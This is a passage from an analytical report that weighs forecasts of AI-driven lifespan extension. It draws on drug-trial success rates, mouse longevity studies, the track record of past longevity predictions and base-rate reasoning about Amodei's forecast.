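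This figure depends heavily on which diseases the reviews covered. More than half of the 281 treatments were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only about 1 percent of those won approval, compared with about 10 percent of the rest. But scientists may be more likely to review fields where some treatments have already succeeded, which would make the overall figure too high. *The 5% Problem*, a review of the debate, adds that some treatments fail because they lack funding or are hard to manufacture, which does not show that animals are poor models.

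Animal and human results agreed more often than the approval rate suggests. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79 percent of animal studies were positive, compared with 62 percent of human studies and 50 percent of randomized trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many of the animal studies and small early trials were wrong in the same direction, because they often lacked randomization and blinding. Stroke researchers also often tested treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In one line of cancer research, a virus that attacks tumors shrank 80 to 100 percent of tumors in animals but at most 24 percent in people.

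Drugs also often turn out to be useful for something else. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* follows 83 drugs that were tested in rodents with acute injuries and then in human trials. Regulators approved three as new drugs for the injury researchers had tested them on, but 29 had approval for another use. Resveratrol was among the 27 without any approval.

### From phase 1 to approval

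Four large studies estimate that a drug entering phase 1, which has already passed its animal tests, has a 7 to 14 percent chance of eventual approval. The most widely quoted estimate comes from BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade group. BIO calculated the success rate of each phase and multiplied the rates together, according to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* applies the same method to newer data. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used a much larger database in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) compared the number of drugs that entered phase 1 with the number approved in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*.

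| Count | Period | Sample | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 2006–2015 | 7,455 programs at 1,103 companies | 9.6 percent |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 21,143 compounds | 13.8 percent |
| Norstella | 2014–2023 | Programs in an industry database | 6.7 percent |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | 2,092 compounds at 18 large companies | 14.3 percent |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as an attempt. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted only a drug's first approval. A cancer drug that fails against five types of cancer and works against a sixth is one success by that method, but one success in six attempts if each disease is counted separately.

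According to Norstella, 47 percent of drugs that enter phase 1 pass it. The rate is 28 percent for phase 2, 55 percent for phase 3 and 92 percent for regulatory approval. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients. BIO found that drugs for common chronic diseases did worse than average, which is a bad sign for drugs that target aging, the most common chronic condition.

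### How AI-discovered drugs have done

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first widely cited count of how drugs from companies built around AI fared in clinical trials. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, 24 of these drugs had completed phase 1 by December 2023, and 21 had succeeded. Ten had completed phase 2, and four had succeeded. The phase 1 success rate of 88 percent was far above the industry's usual 40 to 65 percent, but the phase 2 rate of 40 percent was typical for the industry. With only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

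*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) summarizes the newest success rates, which show the same pattern. IQVIA, a company that sells data on the drug industry, compared AI-assisted drugs from small companies with other drugs from similar companies over the latest three years. Of the AI-assisted drugs, 75 percent passed phase 1, well above the rate for the other drugs, but they passed phase 2 about as often as the others. Too few had finished phase 3 to compare, and the sample was small. Success rates across the industry had not changed.

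*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, presented by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counted 117 AI-assisted drugs that had entered human trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports that 60 of these had completed phase 1 by December 2025 and eight had completed phase 2. A drug can complete a phase without passing it. As of July 2026, IntuitionLabs knew of no AI-discovered drug that had been approved.

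*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a good explanation for the contrast between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including how the body absorbs it and whether it is safe at useful doses, and AI is good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. For example, the British company BenevolentAI developed BEN-2293, an eczema treatment, to act on a target its software had proposed. In a trial of 91 adults, the drug was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation.

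Some of the phase 1 advantage may also come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that much of the data comes from their own announcements.

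If the gain in phase 1 is real and everything else stays at Norstella's rates, the chance of approval rises from 6.7 percent to about 10.6 percent. That would be valuable to the industry but far short of a tenfold improvement.

### The Interventions Testing Program

The best animal evidence on drugs meant to slow aging comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging set up in the early 2000s. Any scientist can propose a compound. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas then give it to mice at the same time, in the same food and at the same dose, and record when the animals die.

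The mice come from a cross of four inbred strains, so each has a different mix of genes. Mice from a single inbred strain are nearly identical genetically, so a drug may work in them only because it corrects that strain's particular weakness. The three laboratories together use more than 100 mice of each sex for each treatment, and about twice as many untreated mice. That gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in average lifespan, even if one laboratory's results are unusable.

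Repeating the tests at different laboratories is useful. In one round, the untreated mice at one laboratory died unusually early, which made some of the drugs look better than they were. A scientist working only there would probably have published a false success.

By 2024 the program had reported on about 50 compounds, and about a dozen had lengthened life in at least one sex. The table gives the increase in median lifespan for the best-known successes.

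| Treatment | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin with acarbose | 34 percent | 28 percent |
| Rapamycin, high dose | 23 percent | 26 percent |
| Acarbose, a diabetes drug | 22 percent | 5 percent |
| 17-alpha-estradiol, a weak form of estrogen | 19 percent | None |
| Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug | 14 percent | None |
| Aspirin | 8 percent | None |

Most of the successful compounds worked only in male mice, and nobody fully understands why. If people responded to the best combination as well as male mice did, a life expectancy of 80 would rise to 107 years.

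Many famous compounds failed. Resveratrol, the starting point for Sirtris, did not lengthen the mice's lives at any dose the program tried. Neither did curcumin, green tea extract, fish oil or nicotinamide riboside, a popular supplement that raises levels of NAD. Males given metformin, the drug that Barzilai wants to test in the TAME trial, lived about 7 percent longer, but the difference could have been due to chance. Fisetin, a plant compound that kills senescent cells, had lengthened the lives of old mice in a 2018 study, but the program found no benefit at the dose and schedule it used.

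### Why mouse gains may shrink in people

About 80 percent of the program's mice die of cancer, compared with 22 percent of Americans, so a drug that only slowed tumors could seem to slow aging in mice. If a drug halved cancer deaths at every age and did nothing else, mice would live about two months longer, or 8 percent, according to the Gompertz law, because their mortality doubles about every three months. People would gain about 16 months, or less than 2 percent. Rapamycin slows the growth of tumors, which may explain a large part of its effect on lifespan, though it also improves some aspects of old mice's health unrelated to cancer.

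Short-lived animals also tend to respond more strongly to the same change. Weakening a hormone signal related to insulin and growth hormone can double the life of a worm. Mice that lack the receptor for growth hormone live roughly 20 to 50 percent longer, depending on the study. People with Laron syndrome are born with the same defect. A team that followed about 100 of them in Ecuador for 22 years found no diabetes and almost no cancer, but they did not live noticeably longer than their relatives. Many died from accidents, alcohol or seizures, so the comparison is imperfect, but a large benefit like the one in worms should have been visible.

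One explanation is that wild mice usually die young, so natural selection has done little to equip them for a long life. A simple signal can then switch on defenses that mice normally leave idle, while people may already use most of theirs.

Aging also has many interacting causes, and a drug that helps with one can make another worse. Rapamycin raises blood sugar in mice and acarbose lowers it, which is one reason the program combined them. Researchers could work this out in mice that ate the same food and took no other medicine. Seventy-year-olds differ in their illnesses and often take several drugs, so a combination that helps one may harm another.

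Some of the program's successful compounds are approved medicines, and large human trials have measured their effect on deaths. The drugs rank differently in these trials than they do in mice. Acarbose, one of the most effective in male mice, did not measurably reduce deaths among 6,522 Chinese patients with heart disease and early signs of diabetes. Captopril, a blood pressure drug, lengthened the lives of female mice by only 4 or 5 percent, but in a 1992 trial it cut deaths by 19 percent among people whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack.

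The closest thing to a direct test of a mouse result in healthy people is ASPREE, an aspirin trial. Researchers gave a low daily dose of aspirin or a placebo to 19,114 older people in Australia and the United States, most of them over 70, and followed them for nearly five years. In the aspirin group 5.9 percent died, compared with 5.2 percent in the placebo group.

These trials were too short to rule out a small effect on aging. If acarbose had slowed aging by a fifth from the day patients first took it, deaths over five years would have fallen by only about 4 percent, which the trial could not have detected. The trials do show that results in mice poorly predict how many lives a drug will save over a few years.

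### One compound's chances

If a laboratory reports that a new compound lengthens the lives of mice, the rates above give a rough estimate of the chance that it will do the same for healthy people. The last column of the table assumes that AI keeps its advantage in phase 1 and also doubles the success rate in phase 2, which it has not yet done.

| Step | Chance at past rates | Chance with better AI |
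|---|---|---|
| The Interventions Testing Program confirms the result | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| The compound reaches human trials | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| It passes phase 1 | 47 percent | 75 percent |
| It passes phase 2 for some disease | 28 percent | 56 percent |
| It passes phase 3 | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| Regulators approve it | 92 percent | 92 percent |
| It also lengthens healthy people's lives | 20 percent (a guess) | 20 percent (a guess) |
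| All of the above | 0.16 percent, or 1 in 625 | 0.51 percent, or 1 in 195 |

The success rates for the steps from human trials to approval multiply to 3.3 percent, close to the 5 percent that Ineichen and colleagues counted directly. The 20 percent for the last step has no such support, because nobody has yet found a drug that passes it, and aspirin, the only compound put through a similar test, failed.

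At past success rates, researchers would need to test about 430 such compounds for an even chance of finding one that works. The program has reported on about three a year, so testing 430 would take more than a century. With better AI, they would need about 135, which would take 45 years at the same pace. Governments could shorten both times by funding more mouse studies.

The estimate may be too low because the steps are not independent, and a drug that slowed aging should have a better than average chance against any disease of old age. Approved drugs, such as rapamycin, can also skip most of the steps. But the estimate covers only the chance of some benefit. A drug that lengthened life by two years would count as a success but would do little to raise life expectancy toward 150.

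### Where AI could improve the odds

AI has already improved the design of molecules. The next gain is most likely to come in phase 2, at least for diseases with plenty of human data. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics links their target to the disease. AI systems can search the DNA and medical records of hundreds of thousands of volunteers for such links. They can also search tissue samples from patients, as Insilico's software did when it chose TNIK.

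AI could also choose better compounds to test in mice by learning from the thousands of published lifespan experiments in worms and flies. Researchers would still have to wait about three years for the mice to grow old and die, but they could test many more compounds at once.

Some delays come from how trials are run and regulated rather than from a lack of knowledge. In an essay for Asimov Press, Teslo suggests that AI could help trials choose hospitals, find suitable patients and draft documents for regulators, but she expects changing the rules to help more. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the organizers notify the regulator, and people in the industry told her that this is about twice as fast as the American system. Faster early trials would also produce the human data that AI needs.

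The hardest step for AI to improve is finding out whether a drug that lengthens the lives of mice also does so in people. AI could learn only from a few large human trials of such drugs. Most of these trials enrolled people who were already ill, and no drug has been confirmed to work against aging. More capable AI could make better use of the existing evidence, for example by reanalyzing old trials of captopril and canagliflozin for effects on several diseases at once. But it cannot work out from mice alone which of their responses people share. Finding that out requires giving the most promising drugs to healthy older people and recording how long they live.

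## How the earlier forecasts were reasoned, compared with the AI claim

The earlier forecasters relied on very different technologies, but their arguments had much in common. The table lists the main cases, with the AI claim last. It also shows who stood to gain, meaning those who could expect money, research funds or readers if the public believed the forecast, whether or not it was true.

| Case | Theory of aging | Best evidence at the time | Step from evidence to forecast | Date given | Who stood to gain | Outcome |
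|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gland extracts and grafts, 1889–1930s | Shortage of a gland's product | Thyroid extract cured myxedema; old animals revived | Old age is a deficiency too | None | Surgeons, extract makers | No longer lives |
| Sour milk, 1900s | Poisons from gut bacteria | Microscope studies of old tissue | Lactic acid would stop the poisoning | None | Sellers of soured milk | No proof of longer lives |
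| Immortal chicken cells, 1912–1930s | Cells age only in bad conditions | Carrel's culture | What a cell can do, a body can do | 2000, for lives of 200 years | Newspapers, magazines | Normal cells stop dividing |
| Slowing the clock, 1970 | An unknown biological clock | Underfed rodents lived 20–40 percent longer | Rodent methods would work in people | 1990 | Researchers seeking funds | No proven treatment |
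| Cross-links, 1977 | Molecules tie together | Tissues stiffen with age | Cutting the links would restore youth | None | Bjorksten's own research | Leading drug abandoned |
| Telomerase, 1996 | Telomeres run out | Telomeres shorten as cells divide | Cells that keep dividing make a lasting body | 2016 | Geron's shareholders, authors | No longer human lives |
| Sirtuins, 2004–2013 | Weak defenses against damage | Resveratrol helped overfed mice | A pill would copy a sparse diet | 2014–2016 | Sirtris's founders and investors | No approved drug |
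| Senescent cells, 2016–2025 | Cells that stop dividing do harm | Engineered mice lived 17–35 percent longer | A drug would do the same in people | 2026, for first revenue | Unity's founders and investors | Company dissolved |
| Damage repair and escape velocity, since 2001 | Several kinds of damage | Rising life expectancy; single repairs in animals | Gains would add up and speed up | 2011, now 2032 (Kurzweil); 2036 (de Grey) | De Grey's foundations, authors | Early dates missed, later ones open |
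| AI, since 2024 | None in particular | Past gains in life expectancy; long-lived animals; AI's results | AI would do a century of biology in 5–10 years | About 2032–2038 | AI companies and their investors | Open |

None of the eight efforts, from gland extracts to senescent cells, has lengthened the lives of healthy people. Comfort's forecast for 1990 depended on trials that nobody ran, so counting it as a failure is a little harsh.

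### Steps that recur

Most of the forecasters identified a real change that comes with age and mistook it for the whole of aging. Hormone levels do fall, cross-links build up and senescent cells become more common. If one of these changes were the main cause of aging, correcting it should stop animals from growing old, but neither telomerase nor clearing senescent cells did that in mice.

The genomics entrepreneur William Haseltine made the opposite mistake. Van Der Weyden's editorial *The promise of immortality* (Medical Journal of Australia, 2003) quotes him as saying that "death is a series of preventable diseases". He expected the human genome to provide the means of preventing them one by one. That plan faces the problem of competing risks, as does Hassabis's hope of curing all disease.

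Forecasters also scaled animal results up to people. Fight Aging!'s *The Past is not a Good Predictor of the Future* reprints part of Tobey's 1929 Technology Review article about a Columbia University experiment. Rats fed one-sixth dried milk and five-sixths wheat lived about 10 percent shorter lives than rats that got twice as much milk. Tobey wondered whether milk was the fountain of youth. Even if people had responded as well as the rats, the average life of just under 60 years would have been about six years longer. The extra milk may only have made up for a poor diet, much as resveratrol later made up for overfeeding.

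People who predicted that very long lives would come soon usually assumed, as Wilson and Kurzweil did, that progress would speed up. A blogger who graded well-known futurists' forecasts in *Futurist predictions* blames many of their errors on this assumption. Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* came out in 1970, based his picture of the future on several rapid trends, including rising travel speeds, just before they leveled off.

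Many forecasters, including Comfort and de Grey, made their predictions conditional on funding. In 2009 Fight Aging! estimated that getting de Grey's repairs to work in mice would cost a billion dollars and take ten years, and that the same project in the 1970s would have needed an effort like the space program. The condition is reasonable because research costs money, but forecasters should also have said how likely it was to be met, and hardly any did.

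### Do forecasters predict their own rescue?

Skeptics suspect that people who forecast the end of aging are hoping to be saved by it. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine named this idea the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Maes, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. The two matched every time, but nobody kept the data.

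Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's remaining life, only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted arrival of AI, whereas the law implies that older people would give much shorter times.

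Human-level AI would not directly save anyone's life, however, so forecasters have less reason for wishful thinking about it than about aging. The next table applies the test to the longevity forecasters who gave dates. The last column gives the approximate age to which an average man of the forecaster's age and country could expect to live at the time of the forecast.

| Forecaster and year | Date of success | His age at that date | Expected age at death |
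|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, 1970 | 1990 | 70 | 73 |
| Fossel, 1996 | 2016 | 65 | 77 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2011 | 63 | 79 |
| Westphal, 2009 | 2016 | 48 | 78 |
| De Grey, 2021 | 2036 | 73 | 82 |
| Amodei, 2024 | 2038 at the latest | 55 | 79 |
| Kurzweil, 2026 | 2032 | 84 | 88 |

Only Comfort's forecast and Kurzweil's latest one fall within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the strict law fits these forecasts little better than it fit those about AI. A weaker version holds, because all seven dates fall within the forecaster's expected lifetime. But the sample is biased toward that result, since people who expect aging to last for centuries rarely get news coverage for saying so. The RAND panel, which had no such reason to choose an early date, settled on 2023, when a panelist who was 40 at the time of the survey would have been 99.

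Kurzweil's case looks most like wishful thinking, since his predicted date has moved from 16 years before his expected death to four years before it. But the gap would shrink for anyone who kept predicting "soon" while growing old. Forecasters may also be thinking of their readers' lifetimes more than their own. Wilson told readers in their twenties that their insurance tables were obsolete, and Steele addressed the title of his essay to people under 50.

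Armstrong and Sotala found better support for a different pattern. About a third of the AI forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date at that distance is close enough to seem important, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. They also reported that experts and amateurs gave the same kinds of dates, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded the kind of argument people gave, not whether they were experts. When Armstrong regrouped the data, the clustering remained but varied by group. Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54 percent of those by researchers working on human-level AI, 27 percent of those by other AI researchers and 47 percent of those by futurists.

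The longevity forecasters in the table looked only 6 to 20 years ahead, so most of them could live to see that they were wrong. Westphal, for example, was 48 when his forecast date passed.

### How well long-range forecasts have done

Studies of forecasts in general show how unusual the longevity record is. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions he studied, all by Americans, had come true or were coming true. Specialists in a subject did no better than other people. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

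In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists grade the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other field, including health, exceeded 50 percent.

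*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents, each forecast looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Comfort's 20-year forecast for 1990, for example, would have passed if it had come true between 1984 and 1996. About 35 percent of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37 percent of those on technology. RAND's 1964 survey did much worse, with 11 successes out of 61. Forecasts that extended measured trends did best, at 48 percent. Those based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time, though nearly all of them came from the RAND survey.

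Across the whole sample, forecasters were as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early, but forecasts that aging would soon be defeated have erred only by being too early.

These percentages are hard to interpret, because anyone can get a high score by making easy predictions. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the Mullins study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that past exercises teach surprisingly little. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and nobody had made simple baseline forecasts to compare with theirs. Mullins had compared the forecasts with random guesses, but this did not convince Muehlhauser. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. RAND's "general immunization", for instance, could mean one universal vaccine or the separate vaccines that already existed in 1964.

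Scores also depend on who does the grading. *Futurist predictions* rates 7 percent of one list of Kurzweil's predictions as correct, while an admirer had scored the same list at 86 percent. It gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent for the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that the blogger read. *The track record of futurists seems fine*, an essay by a head of Open Philanthropy, reports better results. It covers non-fiction predictions that researchers collected from three science-fiction writers, limited to those made for at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke were right about half the time and Robert Heinlein about 35 percent of the time, although all three seem to have put little work into their predictions.

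People who study old forecasts often conclude that futurists are good at judging what is possible but expect it too soon. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives this as an impression from reading many such forecasts. If the impression is right, the failed forecasts in the table are stronger evidence against the predicted dates than against the idea of slowing aging.

### What eight failures are worth

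Laplace's rule of succession can turn such a record into a probability. If something has succeeded S times in T attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a (S + 1)/(T + 2) chance of success. After eight failures in eight attempts, that is 1/10. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of that chance were equally likely before the first attempt.

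The answer depends heavily on which attempts count.

| Reference class | Successes | Chance for the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The eight efforts from glands to senescent cells | 0 of 8 | 10 percent |
| Only the four of these that gave a date for longer human lives | 0 of 4 | 17 percent |
| The eight, plus RAND's survey, Kurzweil's 2011 date, de Grey's mice and Haseltine's genomics | 0 of 12 | 7 percent |
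| Technology forecasts checked by Mullins | 47 of 128 | 37 percent |
| Two hard problems that AI has cracked, protein shapes and the Riemann hypothesis | 2 of 2 | 75 percent |

A skeptic will choose the twelve failures as the comparison, and an enthusiast will choose the two successes. Commenters on *AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong post about the Armstrong and Sotala data, call this "reference class tennis". One of them suggests responding to doubt about which class to use by widening the range of dates in both directions, instead of trusting whichever class feels natural.

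If we count years instead of attempts, the estimate still depends on where the count starts. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose that if something has not happened in T years, its chance of happening in the next t years is t/(T + t). Starting from Brown-Séquard's announcement in 1889, the chance that someone will defeat aging by 2038 is 12/149, or 8 percent. The chance is 16 percent starting from the RAND survey in 1964, and 35 percent starting from de Grey's article in 2004.

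All these figures are probably too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule gives an event a 50 percent chance before anyone has tried it. In 1889 it would have given Brown-Séquard even odds of defeating aging with testicular extract. The post recommends the formula 1/(N + M + 2) instead, where N is the number of failures and M is chosen to make the starting chance reasonable. If the first attempt had a 1 in 20 chance, M is 18, and eight failures lower the chance to 1 in 28. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, M is 98, and eight failures lower it only to 1 in 108.

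The eight failures therefore matter less than they seem to, because they should barely change the estimate of someone who already thought success very unlikely. The strongest reasons for a low starting estimate are that an average life of 150 would require mortality to fall 430-fold and that any one compound is unlikely to reach patients.

The eight failures are also not independent. Sirtris was trying to reproduce with a drug the effect of the sparse diets that Comfort had recommended. The enthusiasts for chicken cells and for telomerase both drew conclusions about how long a body could live from how long a cell could live. If the eight amount to only three separate attempts, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 20 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent. But AI faces the obstacles that all eight faced, such as unreliable mouse results and slow trials.

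The rule also doesn't account for better tools, as a commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected. For example, by the end of 2025 mathematicians had failed for 166 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the rule gave a 1 in 168 chance of a proof in 2026. AI proved it that November. This example is chosen with hindsight, and many other old problems remained unsolved that year, but it shows that a long run of failures can end abruptly when the method changes.

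### "This time is different"

Supporters of longevity research make the same point about biology. Fight Aging! said its own was "the first generation to have possession of the necessary scientific knowledge" to extend life greatly, and argued that the past is a terrible guide to the future of technology. This is a serious reply, because Voronoff did not know that the immune system would destroy his grafts, and nobody in Comfort's time could edit a gene or return an old cell to a younger state.

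But earlier generations also had new tools and cited them. The gland doctors could point to insulin, and Wilson to the research of the 1970s. Explaining why earlier forecasters failed doesn't make a forecast reliable either. Kaku wrote that other futurists had gone wrong by relying on one person's narrow view, while he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who forecast space colonies by about 2010, gave more space to his predecessors' mistakes than any other futurist in *Futurist predictions*. The blogger could not find a correct one among O'Neill's predictions that had come due.

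A new tool makes these forecasts more plausible if it removes the obstacle that stopped earlier attempts. The discovery of insulin did not show whether old age was a hormone deficiency. Gene editing lets researchers test causes of aging in animals far more precisely, but it does not shorten the wait to see whether people live longer.

### What is new in the AI claim

Amodei's forecast avoids the most common mistake in the table because it does not depend on one theory of aging. If sirtuins turn out to matter little, AI can try something else, and it could pursue many approaches at once. If 20 independent approaches each had a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 64 percent. The true figure would be lower because the approaches would share many obstacles, but a broad search is still more likely to succeed than Sirtris or Unity was.

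He also conceded the main limits in advance, which few of the earlier enthusiasts did, and AI has already succeeded on hard problems in other fields. Armstrong and Sotala argued that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, which they called "grind", but not when it requires insight, as the Riemann hypothesis does. AI can now help to supply such insights, but testing a drug for aging is mostly grind, and how long it takes is easy to predict.

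Amodei's forecast depends mainly on powerful AI being built, whereas Comfort's and de Grey's depended on funding that never came, so nobody could fairly test their forecasts. Companies are spending heavily to build powerful AI, and it may arrive soon. If it does and lifespans do not change in the following decade, Amodei will not be able to say that his condition was never met.

Like Comfort, Amodei reasons from longer-lived rodents to people, and like Kurzweil, he extends a historical trend and assumes that progress will speed up. Unlike Kurzweil, he gives a cause for the acceleration, research done by AI, but this would mainly speed up discovery.

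Amodei's forecast also combines a prediction of powerful AI with a prediction that lifespans will double, and these two kinds of prediction have very different track records. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate in computing, the field that includes AI. The lifespan prediction is about the technology's effect on health, and Wise found that forecasters predict the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Amodei has largely been right about AI, but for this reason his success there is weaker evidence about lifespan than it seems.

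Amodei sounded most certain in the video for people who might buy Anthropic's shares, much as Westphal was careful with reporters while selling investors a grander idea. Commercial interest doesn't prove a forecast wrong, and Amodei has also called for slower progress in AI, which could cost his company money.
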